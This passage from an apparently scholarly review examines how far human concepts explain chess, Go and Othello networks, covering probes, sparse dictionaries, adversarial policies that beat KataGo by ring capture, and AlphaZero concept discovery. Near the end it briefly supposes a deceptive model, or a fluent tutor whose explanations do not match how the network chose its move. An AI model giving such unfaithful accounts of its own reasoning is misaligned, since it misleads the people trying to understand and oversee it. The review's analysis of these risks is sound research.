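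### Three meanings of coverage

The simplest measure of how much of a network human concepts cover is the share of its features that have a tested description. This share depends on the dictionary used to define the features. If a larger dictionary splits one unexplained feature into ten, the share falls even though people understand the network as well as before. Researchers can also raise the share by choosing a dictionary that suits human concepts. Jiao and colleagues, for example, chose among dictionaries for Maia-2 by how well their features matched 93 labelled properties of the board. This made sense for their purpose of strengthening particular concepts, but it would bias an estimate of how human the network's features are.

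A second measure is the share of the variation in the activations that the named features reproduce, calculated like a probe's r². This gives more weight to features that contribute more. Lin and colleagues report this share for all the features together, named and unnamed. It is above 0.6 for every transcoder and Lorsa module, and lowest for Lorsa in the middle layers. They also report that the average length of the error is less than 0.3 times the average length of the output. This second figure can look better than the first because reproducing the part of the output that is the same in every position reduces the error but doesn't count towards the share of variation.

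In the worst modules, up to 40% of the variation may be missing from the replacements before anyone tries to name a feature. The errors could also accumulate if all thirty replacements were used at once. The experiments on the missed checkmate don't test this, because they edited features within the original network, which still contained everything the replacements failed to reproduce.

The most relevant measure for explaining moves is how often the network would choose the same move using only the named features. Named features that reproduce 95% of the variation could still fail this test if the missing 5% decides between two moves. In the mate-in-one position, the network's scores for its three main moves, before conversion to probabilities, are 2.26, 2.04 and 1.95, so an error of a few tenths could change its choice.

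Researchers already use a similar test for complete dictionaries. They replace a layer's activations with the dictionary's approximation and calculate

loss recovered = (H₀ − H) / (H₀ − H₁)

where H₁ is the original network's prediction error, H is its error with the approximation, and H₀ is its error when they set the layer's activations to zero. If these are 1.0, 1.2 and 5.0, the dictionary recovers 95% of the loss. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features did equally well on such measures, although the larger ones matched more facts about the board. A good score therefore doesn't mean that the features are the ones people would look for. Jiao and colleagues report that their approximations closely preserve Maia-2's move choices, but these use all 16,384 features of a dictionary, whether or not anyone has named them.

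| What one might measure | Available figure |
|---|---|
| Human board facts that sparse features recover | 0.48 (coverage) and 0.85 (reconstruction) in chess, by Karvonen and colleagues' main results |
| Variation that all features reproduce | Above 0.6 in each part of Leela, according to Lin and colleagues |
| Share of all features with a tested description | None in these studies |
| Variation that named features alone reproduce | None in these studies |
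| Moves that named features alone preserve | None in these studies |

The figures that would show how much is left over are missing. An estimate for Leela would require describing a random sample of features, including those nobody recognises, and testing how well the network plays without the features that have no description. Until someone does this, we can't tell from the 21 features in the table whether the network is mostly understandable to people.

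## Where do the apparent matches with human concepts break down?

Even when researchers have found a human concept in a network, the match may hold only in some layers, or in ordinary positions but not unusual ones.

### Six concepts in a grandmaster-level network

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov and colleagues probed the 270-million-parameter network that Ruoss's team had trained to predict Stockfish's estimates. They looked for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares from which enemy pawns can't drive a knight away). Their positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, which contains 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme.

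The network has eighteen layers, and the researchers probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. In the early layers, the best probes were up to about 85% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%.

They also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, with 40 for each concept. Strong players labelled them. The table shows the accuracy of one kind of probe on standard chess and Chess960.

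| Concept | Trained and tested on ordinary chess | Trained on ordinary chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Pawn advances on the a-, b- and c-files | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
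| Pawn advances on the f-, g- and h-files | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |

Lomasov's team concludes that the representations a network uses to win games diverge from human thinking, and that AI systems develop "increasingly alien intelligence" as training improves their performance. On this reading, the early layers represent the board much as people do, and the later layers support strong play because they represent it differently.

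The Chess960 results support this only weakly. The paper describes the fall in accuracy as 10–20%, but the falls across its three kinds of probe range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6. If each test compared a concept's 40 positions with 40 others, chance could move an accuracy of 72% by about ten points in either direction. Accuracy fell in all eighteen comparisons, so the decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

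The decline could also come from the probes. A probe trained on ordinary chess may rely on details that usually accompany an outpost, such as where the other pieces stand, and these may differ in Chess960. Training probes on Chess960 positions didn't generally restore their accuracy, but those probes had only 240 positions to learn from.

The network may represent outposts less clearly in Chess960, but it also plays that variant much worse, at closer to amateur level. It may therefore lack a skill that human players have. To show alien skill, it would have to play well without the human concept.

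### What the probes were reading

The fall from layer 2 to layer 15 is larger, but it can be explained without assuming that the network uses non-human concepts. The network receives a position as text, followed by a move to evaluate. Two of the three kinds of probe, including the one in the table, read only the 1,024 activations for the move, and the researchers used the move the network rated highest.

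In an early layer, these activations probably still encode the move fairly directly. A pawn advance from b4 to b5 is a strong clue that the position belongs under "pawn advances on the a-, b- and c-files", regardless of what the network has computed about the rest of the board. Near the end of the network, the same activations have to supply an estimate of the winning chances, and other information is less useful there. Lomasov and colleagues give no scores for the raw input or an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the early accuracy the network contributed.

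The third kind of probe uses the activations for the whole text, but it was only 57% to 67% accurate on ordinary chess. It may have had too few examples, since the Strategic Test Suite is far smaller than the sets of positions that McGrath's team used.

### Late layers prepare a move

AlphaZero's later layers also became less informative about some of Stockfish's scores, and Leela's design suggests why this might happen. Jenner and colleagues explain that Leela calculates each move's score from the final activations of just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it goes to. By the last layer, those activations must contain everything that affects the score. A knight outpost elsewhere on the board may have influenced the calculation earlier, but the network no longer needs to represent it separately. We would therefore expect some strategic concepts to fade in the last layers even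 if a network used only human concepts to choose its moves.

Sandmann and colleagues applied Leela's policy head to each of its fifteen layers (numbered from 0) and entered the resulting players in a tournament.

| Moves chosen from | Elo |
|---|---|
| The encoded input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the normal output) | 2268 |

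Playing strength improves quickly up to layer 5, then changes little until about layer 10. The last three layers add over 1,100 rating points. This rise is weak evidence that strong play comes from the least human layers, because the policy head was trained to use only the last layer's output. An early layer may contain useful information that the head can't use, so a low rating doesn't mean that the layer contains little information about chess. The late layers also build on what the earlier ones have computed, so the rise in strength depends on the earlier layers too.

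The moves Leela favours change from layer to layer in a way a chess player can follow. In one puzzle, White can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing a knight. Before the first layer, the network favours queen moves. The early layers favour captures, and by layer 9 the network favours checks. At layer 12 it favours bringing a rook into play, and only the final output favours the knight sacrifice. The ranking of moves in the middle layers is almost uncorrelated with the final ranking, so the later layers don't just strengthen an early choice.

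A player would also recognise the last layers' preference for safe moves, which sometimes makes Leela reject a winning sacrifice. In 63.4% of the puzzles where this happens, the winning move is still the first choice after the attention part of the last layer, so the final MLP changes the decision. In 97.0% of these puzzles, Leela's own value head gives the player making the move better chances after the rejected move than after the chosen one, so superior judgment doesn't explain the rejection.

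People can therefore describe much of how the late layers affect the choice of move, but the activations may still encode king safety in a form no player would recognise. Sandmann's team thinks it likely that Leela has features that don't correspond neatly to Stockfish's formulas.

The descriptions available to researchers may also suit early layers better. In a thesis, Zhang looks for readable rules that predict when each sparse feature of a game-playing transformer is active. In the first layer, 58.1% of the transcoder's features fit a rule almost perfectly (an F1 score above 0.99), compared with 1.8% in layer 5. Zhang attributes the unexplained features mainly to a lack of suitable descriptors from which to build the rules, rather than to the rules being too simple in form. Such descriptors are easy to write for pieces and squares, and early layers are close to these. A lower score in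 later layers can therefore mean that researchers lack the right descriptors, and people might still be able to learn the features.

### Does greater skill make the computation less human?

Comparing stronger and weaker players would be a better test, because depth isn't the same as playing strength. Such comparisons mostly go against Lomasov's reading. Many human concepts became easier to detect as AlphaZero improved, although its match with Stockfish's threats score later declined. Human concepts also often became clearer in networks that imitated stronger players.

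Maia-3 allows a closer comparison, because the same network can be set to different ratings. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (September 2026), David Litman reports that the network relies more on deeper attention heads when the rating is set higher. One might have expected the opposite because, as the psychologist Tom Griffiths suggested according to Litman, a more skilled network should detect a fork earlier, so that more of the later layers can use the information.

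The paper finds that one head in layer 2 contributes about the same amount to forks at every setting. Two deeper heads, in layers 5 and 7, contribute four to eight times as much to knight forks at the highest setting as at the lowest, and at the highest setting they account for 30% of the total effect of all heads. The head in layer 5 connects squares that are a knight's move apart. Its strongest connections tend to run from a valuable piece to a square where a knight could attack both that piece and another. This is deeper computation at a higher level of skill, and a chess player can understand it.

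Harder problems didn't generally cause a larger shift toward deeper layers. Relative to the best alternative move, the correct move's computation shifted 0.15 layers deeper for checkmates in one, 0.10 for checkmates in two and 0.12 for checkmates in three. The shift was 0.51 layers for knight forks against the king and queen, and there was no measurable difference for sacrifices. The kind of move therefore mattered more than how far ahead the player had to look.

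Litman bases the description of these heads on maps of their connections and hasn't tested it by editing individual connections. The results show that deeper computation and stronger play don't have to be less human, but a self-taught network might develop differently from one that imitates people.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

A network can also match a human concept in ordinary positions but depart from it in unusual ones. The best example comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does.

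A program called the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It had access to KataGo's policy and value for any position but not to the network's parameters. An early version won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which made KataGo lose under the scoring rules. After the researchers prevented this, the adversary learned another way to win.

The adversary begins by placing a small group of stones in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that link up into a ring. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring. In one game, the adversary started the inner group on move 20 and the encirclement on move 74. KataGo could have saved its ring at any time until move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

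KataGo's value output typically gave it more than a 99% chance of winning for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. Searching further ahead helped, but not enough:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Even amateurs can beat the adversary, so it succeeds by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

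People can exploit the weakness too. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won over 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

More search can sometimes make up for the network's mistake. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move after about 1,600 simulations, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000 simulations. But in five positions from games that it lost with a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

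### Looking for the cause inside the network

Go players call a group alive if the opponent can't capture it. KataGo's network appears to treat some rings of stones as alive when they are about to die. To check whether the ring itself causes the error, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. KataGo's stones formed a complete ring in only one position of each pair, but both positions had the same liberties (empty points next to a group), the same groups that could survive and the same best moves. Many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions very differently.

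The researchers then compared the activations for each pair. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but in layer 26 two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board. These channels did not differ this way for a control pair in which the ring was already broken in both positions. They also changed in a similar way when KataGo's developer trained the network on positions with rings.

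This finding shows where a difference appears, but not what causes it. Wang's team didn't edit the channels to see whether KataGo would then evaluate rings correctly. The versions of the network with and without the extra training also began to differ before layer 26, so these channels may only pass on an error that begins in an earlier layer.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, has proposed an explanation, which he sets out in the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. To judge whether a group is in danger, the network needs to know how many liberties it has. KataGo's convolutions pass information between neighbouring points, so each stone could tell the next one how many liberties there are in the part of the group behind it:

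message from s to t = liberties next to s + messages to s from its other neighbours in the group

A stone would then add its own liberties to the messages it receives. (Wu's version also corrects for liberties that touch several stones.) This counting method works if the group forms a line or branches like a tree, because information about each liberty can reach a stone by only one route.

In a ring, the messages can keep circulating. Suppose twelve stones form the border of a 4 × 4 square and have three liberties in total, each next to a different stone. After twelve steps, a stone that touches none of these liberties has received a count of three from each direction, for a total of six. After twenty-four steps, its total is twelve. The group seems to have many liberties, although the opponent needs only three moves to capture it.

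A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which takes more of the network's capacity. Self-play put little training pressure on KataGo to learn such a method. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. He also found that KataGo's errors disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the inner group remained surrounded. He was over 70% confident that his account was broadly right, but said he had no direct confirmation. Nobody has yet found the faulty counting method he proposed in KataGo's activations.

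### Three attempts at a defence

Convolutions may not be the cause of the problem, since a network without them had the same weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can pass information between distant points without going through their neighbours. It learned only from games against itself, so it couldn't have picked up the weakness from KataGo's games. With enough search, the program won two out of three games against professionals, but a new adversary still beat it by capturing rings.

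This counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolutions. The transformer may also have learned a shortcut that usually works, since large rings are rare in its games too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that always faces an opponent with the same weakness may never learn that a ring can be dangerous. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

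Tseng's team tested two other defences. KataGo's developer had started a small share of self-play games from hand-picked positions with rings. For the second defence, they trained KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo learned to defend against it. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against each defence.

| Defence | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
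|---|---|---|
| Practice on hand-picked rings (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries used rings. The defences made attacks harder, and the separate adversary's win rate fell to 4% when KataGo had 4,096 simulations. KataGo also learned to beat almost every time the particular adversaries it trained against. But changing the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it could make the attack work again, although people find these variations about equally easy to defend against.

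Tseng's team concludes that the programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, which amateurs learn easily. This may overstate KataGo's failure, since a few of its channels react strongly to whether a ring is complete. If Wu is right, KataGo misjudges how many liberties a ring has, which it could do even while detecting the ring.

### When two concepts agree almost everywhere

KataGo's estimate of whether a group is alive must usually agree with the human concept, or it couldn't play so well. A probe would therefore give a misleadingly good result. Suppose a researcher tests a probe for living groups on 30,000 positions, 30 of which contain a large ring in danger. If the network is wrong about every ring and right about everything else, the probe can still be 99.9% accurate, even though the adversary can create a ring in nearly every game.

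The same problem affects explanations. "KataGo left the group alone because it had plenty of liberties" may be a faithful explanation for an ordinary group. For a ring, "liberties" would be the wrong word for what the network computed. If Wu's account is correct, the quantity the network computes equals the number of liberties for most groups but exceeds it for rings.

But humans could still understand this difference. Any Go player could learn a short description like "It counts some liberties more than once when the stones form a ring." KataGo's version of the concept is also worse than the human one, because it loses games. As with Chess960, the network differs from humans here because it lacks skill.

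### Many local rules in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT may show a different kind of mismatch, in which a network gets nearly the same answers as a person but calculates them differently. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on the Alignment Forum, argues that the network probably works out the board encoded in its activations, and then the legal moves, by combining many independent rules, each for a small part of the board, instead of applying one general procedure.

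The network seems to use a rule when a player puts a disc on a4 while b4 and c4 are occupied. The rule shifts the activations for b4, c4 and d4 towards "the opponent's disc". This is sometimes wrong, because b4 or c4 may belong to the player to move. Other rules in later layers then correct the mistake.

The evidence is stronger for legal moves. A person can learn the rule for legal moves once and apply it anywhere. Across the board, 1,036 arrangements of discs make some move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. The researchers found 610 single neurons that each detect a group of these arrangements for one move almost perfectly. In layers 4 to 6, these neurons cover 75.2% of the arrangements.

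When the researchers removed such neurons from layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5% on average, while other moves hardly changed. The effect is specific but small, so the network must also use other information. Removing similar neurons from the last layer raised the move's probability by 15%. The researchers suggest that the last-layer neurons help even out the probabilities, because the training games consist of random legal moves.

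A reader who replied to the report questioned whether the network could use a neater method. People update an Othello board one move at a time, using the previous board to see which discs the next move flips. Othello-GPT can't do this because it completes its representation of every board at about the same layer, so the previous board is ready too late to help with the next one. The network has to work with partly finished boards, and rules that are probably right may be a sensible way to do so. Even a general rule for legal moves would have to be applied separately to each square, so it might not save much computation.

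The report also does not rule out a single short algorithm working alongside the local rules. A later post, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, tested one theory of how the network determines which discs have flipped and found it was wrong. The post calls this result possible "mild evidence against" the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules, but it tested only a very specific set of such rules.

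The match with the human concept can be robust even if the network uses local rules. Othello-GPT's predictions were still accurate when Li and colleagues edited its activations to represent impossible boards. Local rules could explain this, because an impossible board can still contain the familiar lines of discs that make a move legal. The report suggests that the network's rare illegal moves may come from cases its rules handle badly, but it doesn't examine those errors.

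## Do strong agents hold concepts that people lack, and can people learn them?

KataGo misjudges rings of stones that an amateur would judge correctly, so in that case people have the better concept. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a case where the agent had the better one. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would make that move.

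Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern that people had not thought of and that nobody has understood yet. If so, AlphaGo should have made similar choices in other positions, and someone who learned the pattern should be able to predict those choices. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that pass this kind of test, then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters using chess puzzles.

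### Separating the chosen line from the rejected ones

Probes need human labels, so Schut's team used AlphaZero's tree search to look for concepts that nobody has named. In any position, the search explores many lines of play and selects one. The team assumed that a concept often explains this choice, and that the concept is more strongly present in the network's activations along the chosen line than along a rejected one.

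Let z⁺ₜ be the activations of one layer after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of a rejected line. A concept vector v has one weight for each of the layer's d units, and v · z is the weighted sum of the activations, as in a linear probe. The method looks for the v that solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

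Here T is the length of the line. Minimising the sum of the absolute weights sets most of them to zero, as the sparsity penalty does in McGrath's probes. A vector of zeros would satisfy every constraint as written and have the smallest possible sum, so a working version has to require some positive difference.

Suppose a layer has three units, the lines are two moves long, and the difference must be at least 1. The activations in this table are invented.

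| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, after one move | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Rejected line, after one move | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preferred line, after two moves | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Rejected line, after two moves | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 is higher by 2 on the preferred line both times, while units 2 and 3 are each higher once and lower once. The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a difference of 1 at both points.

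The team added constraints from several rejected lines, including some that follow the preferred line for a few moves before leaving it. They ignored pairs of lines that the search had rated about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece.

The layers they searched have 16,384 units, far more than the number of constraints a few lines of play supply. Some set of weights will nearly always fit, so a vector found in one position may describe only that position. The team therefore looked for other positions, which they call the concept's prototypes, where the same vector gives the preferred line the higher sum at every step. If each step were a coin toss, a meaningless vector would pass a ten-step test in about one of every 1,024 positions. The real rate would be higher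 because successive positions in a line resemble each other, so a large collection of games would contain some prototypes by luck.

Schut's team favoured advanced ideas by choosing positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the network disagreed about the best move. The versions were only 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other.

### Where to search

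The team decided which layers to search by comparing AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. They ran 17,184 positions through the network and calculated the rank of each layer's activations. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to reproduce the activations. If one unit always equalled the sum of two others, the three units would contribute only two directions.

Schut and colleagues treat rank as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts. In layer 19, at the end of the residual blocks, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. In a layer of the policy head, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for human games. They take these differences as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain some concepts that human games lack.

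AlphaZero's games might simply reach a wider variety of positions than human games. The team responds that the network's input has a slightly lower rank for AlphaZero's games (728) than for human games (730). This is weak evidence, because both figures are close to 736, the number of piece-and-square combinations the rules allow (pawns can't stand on the first or last row). The input rank apparently reflects little more than which pieces can stand on which squares, so almost any large collection of games would come close to this limit, regardless of how varied its positions are.

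### Teaching a weaker network

Many of the vectors from this search would be useless or already familiar to chess players. Schut's team kept a concept only if its prototypes could help a weaker network. The student was the latest checkpoint from AlphaZero's training that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. The researchers trained it on some of the prototypes by minimising

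loss = Σ KL(π_teacher, π_student)

where π is a network's move probabilities for a position and KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. They then checked how often student and teacher chose the same move in prototypes that the student had not seen.

For comparison, the team trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the results they show, the student was a checkpoint from 16,000 steps into training, and it improved significantly more from prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it did as well on that concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

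The student trained on prototypes improved more than the student trained on random positions, even when both were tested on random positions. If the first student had learned only the prototypes' concept, we would expect most of the benefit to appear on that concept. Prototypes may therefore be better teaching material in general, perhaps because they come from difficult positions with a clear best plan.

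A student network at this stage also has a lot left to learn. In McGrath's study, Kramnik found that the version from 16,000 training steps misjudged the value of the pieces. A concept that is new to such a network could be familiar to any club player, so this test can show that a concept is useful but not that it is new to people.

The test removed 97.6% of the concepts. The paper attributes this to the rule that student and teacher must agree in fewer than 20% of positions, so the removed concepts aren't necessarily impossible to teach.

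### Measuring novelty

To remove familiar ideas, the team measured how well each concept vector could be rebuilt from the main directions in the activations, first for human games and then for AlphaZero's:

novelty = error with k directions from human games − error with k directions from AlphaZero's games

Each error is the squared distance between the vector and its best approximation. Suppose v = (3, 4), human games vary only along the first unit, and AlphaZero's games vary only along the second. The best human approximation is (3, 0), with an error of 16, and the best AlphaZero approximation is (0, 4), with an error of 9, so the novelty is 16 − 9 = 7. The team kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Of every 1,000 vectors, about 24 would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 of those would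 also pass the novelty test.

Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network. The human set describes how AlphaZero represents the positions that grandmasters reached, which isn't the same as what grandmasters know. A grandmaster may understand a plan well but seldom play it because opponents avoid the positions where it works. The team also found the concept vectors in AlphaZero's games, so the vectors may be easier to rebuild from those games whether or not the ideas are new.

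None of these tests shows that AlphaZero uses the concepts to choose its moves. Researchers can test this by amplifying a concept, that is, adding its vector to the activations, as Nanda and colleagues did with discs in Othello-GPT. In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues amplified strategic concepts that people had labelled, but not the concepts the team had discovered. The main text of the journal version omits this test. The test can support the general method of finding vectors, but a particular discovered vector might only be correlated with whatever made AlphaZero prefer its line.

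### A pawn push in front of the king

Schut and colleagues illustrate one discovered concept with two puzzles. In the first, a bishop moves to g5, which provokes a weakness on h6 and prepares a queen sacrifice. In the second, the queen makes a quiet move to d2, with White's king on b1.

Players learn early on to leave the pawns in front of their king where they are, because these pawns block attacks. They also learn not to give up pieces without winning others of similar value. The line from AlphaZero's search goes against both principles:

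- **Moves 21 to 25.** The queen on d2 protects a pawn on f4 and keeps a black knight off e4. White pushes pawns on the right-hand side of the board and lets Black capture one.
- **Moves 26 and 27.** White pushes the pawn in front of its own king to b4. Black's queen captures it with check, White's king steps into the corner, and the queen retreats.
- **Moves 28 to 30.** White gives up another pawn, brings the queen over to b2, and sacrifices a knight on d5.
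- **Moves 31 and 32.** A white rook slides along its row from h3 to a3, where it attacks Black's queen. When the queen moves away, a white bishop captures on a6.

White has now given up a knight (worth three points) and three pawns (one point each), and has apparently captured only two pawns in return. But White's queen, rook and bishop have all reached the left side of the board, where the missing b-pawn has opened a path for them, and White has the better position.

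The grandmaster who attempted both puzzles missed both ideas. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster said the queen move was useful because it stops the knight and protects f4. Those are ordinary reasons, so a player could choose the correct first move here without thinking of the pawn push.

In both puzzles, a quiet move improves a piece and prepares an unconventional long-term sacrifice. Schut's team admits that it may be unclear what makes this a distinct concept for AlphaZero.

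### Four grandmasters

According to Hewitt and colleagues, each grandmaster in the study had won a world championship in classical chess, blitz or women's classical chess. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last stage at random and never told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle belonged to.

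| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total (by addition) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth grandmaster a final score of 44%, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal reports that this player improved by 6 percentage points, which also fits 16 puzzles better than 15.

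Each grandmaster studied different concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. On the concept behind the pawn push, the score rose from zero to two out of four.

The journal version reports a standard error of 0.12 for the average gain and calls the gain statistically significant. That standard error seems too small, because the usual calculation gives at least about 0.3 for thirteen changes with that pattern and average. The average gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still significant. A cruder test that counts only rises and falls would not show a significant difference, because ten coin tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time.

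The grandmasters faced different puzzles before and after, and the later ones may have been easier. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, so any difference in difficulty is due to chance, which a correct significance test accounts for.

The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. Schut's team mentions in the journal version that studying AlphaZero's lines may have primed the grandmasters to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. The team replies that players at this level always look for such moves. That is probably true in their own games, but in this study they also had to guess which kind of move would count as correct, and seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions would help them guess. The team's experiment with the weaker network had a suitable control, since one student learned from random positions. An equivalent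 control here would be to show some grandmasters AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions.

The results are harder to interpret because a puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. An equally good move would get no credit, and a grandmaster could get full credit without understanding the concept, for example by playing the queen to d2 only to protect f4. The team has withheld the individual answers for privacy reasons, so other researchers can't check how good the rejected moves were. But it has published the puzzles, so someone could repeat the study with more players and a control group.

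In their abstract, Schut and colleagues call this a "preliminary human study" and a proof of concept. Hewitt and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the study, go further and describe the concepts as "alien, but learnable". The scores suggest that the grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero, but don't show that they learned the intended concepts or that those concepts were alien.

### New concepts or familiar ones?

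A strong player would recognize every part of the plan with the pawn push, which improves a piece, gains space and gives up material for an attack. Schut and colleagues say the discovered concepts often combine known ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. They suspect the difference comes from people's fixed habits about which concepts matter in which positions. The discovered concepts therefore seem closer to familiar concepts with unusual weights than to concepts only machines have.

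The team answers that any description in ordinary words will make a concept sound familiar, because the words already refer to familiar ideas. A concept can still be new if it applies to particular arrangements of pieces that require their own way of thinking. This is a fair point, and it also applies to established terms such as "passed pawn".

Even if a familiar-sounding description doesn't count against a concept's novelty, a claim of novelty still needs evidence. A new concept should include a rule, even an unspoken one, for recognising when the idea applies. Otherwise, AlphaZero may simply have calculated in each position that an unusual move worked. The experiment with the weaker network is the best evidence against that explanation, because the student learned from the prototypes to choose the teacher's moves in new positions. But what it learned could still be a familiar idea that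 the early checkpoint had not yet acquired.

Schut's team also drew a graph connecting the discovered concept to concepts that people had labelled. The discovered concept has a positive connection to White's space, and White's space has a negative connection back to it. The team reads this as a plan to gain space that is more likely when White doesn't have much. The concept also has positive connections with recapturing pieces, which may reflect exchanges later in the plan. The graph shows which familiar ideas tend to appear alongside the concept, but not how much of the concept they account for.

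The examples therefore support the idea that AlphaZero combines and weighs known concepts differently from people. It may also have concepts that people lack, but the study doesn't establish that any of the 13 is one.

### Explaining a concept that has no name

The grandmasters learned from examples, as chess students do when a coach gives them several puzzles on the same theme. Researchers don't have to define the concept, so they can't mislead anyone with a wrong definition. But a few examples fit many rules, so someone who studies four positions may learn a rule that differs from AlphaZero's but happens to give the same moves in the next four. Learners also have to work out most of the concept themselves, which is why the team chose some of the best players in the world.

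Linking a concept to familiar ones, as in the graph, gives the learner somewhere to start. "A plan to gain space when you have little of it" is vague, but it rules out many other interpretations of the puzzles.

Hewitt and colleagues tested their proposal to coin new words by adding words to a language model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent them. They made words for human ideas of how long and how varied responses should be, and another for the model's own idea of a good response. A user can then put these words in an ordinary prompt.

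Hewitt and colleagues give several reasons for preferring new words to long descriptions. A short word is easy to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat". An unfamiliar word also reminds people that a machine's concept may differ from the human one it resembles. For instance, researchers found a unit in a language model that matched the sentiment of a text fairly well and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would have preferred a new name, because this one suggests that the unit measures exactly what people mean by sentiment.

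When a language model responds to a new word as intended, that shows the word has a meaning for the model, but people still have to find out what that meaning is. AlphaZero takes only board positions as input, so no one could give it a new word, and a name for one of its concepts would only be a label for people to use.

A conversation could adapt the lesson to the learner. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should help people understand it by tracking what they know and where they are confused. In their thought experiment, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles at the right level and answers questions. The researchers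 have not tested such a tutor.

Kim and colleagues warn that a conversation may miss important parts of what a model does, and may be the wrong tool if the model is deceptive. A conversation is also hard to evaluate, because each learner's replies change the explanation. A fluent tutor could also give a convincing lesson that has nothing to do with how the network chose its move, like the program Jacovi and Goldberg describe. As one safeguard, Kim and colleagues suggest editing the model's activations during the conversation and checking whether its explanations match the effects.

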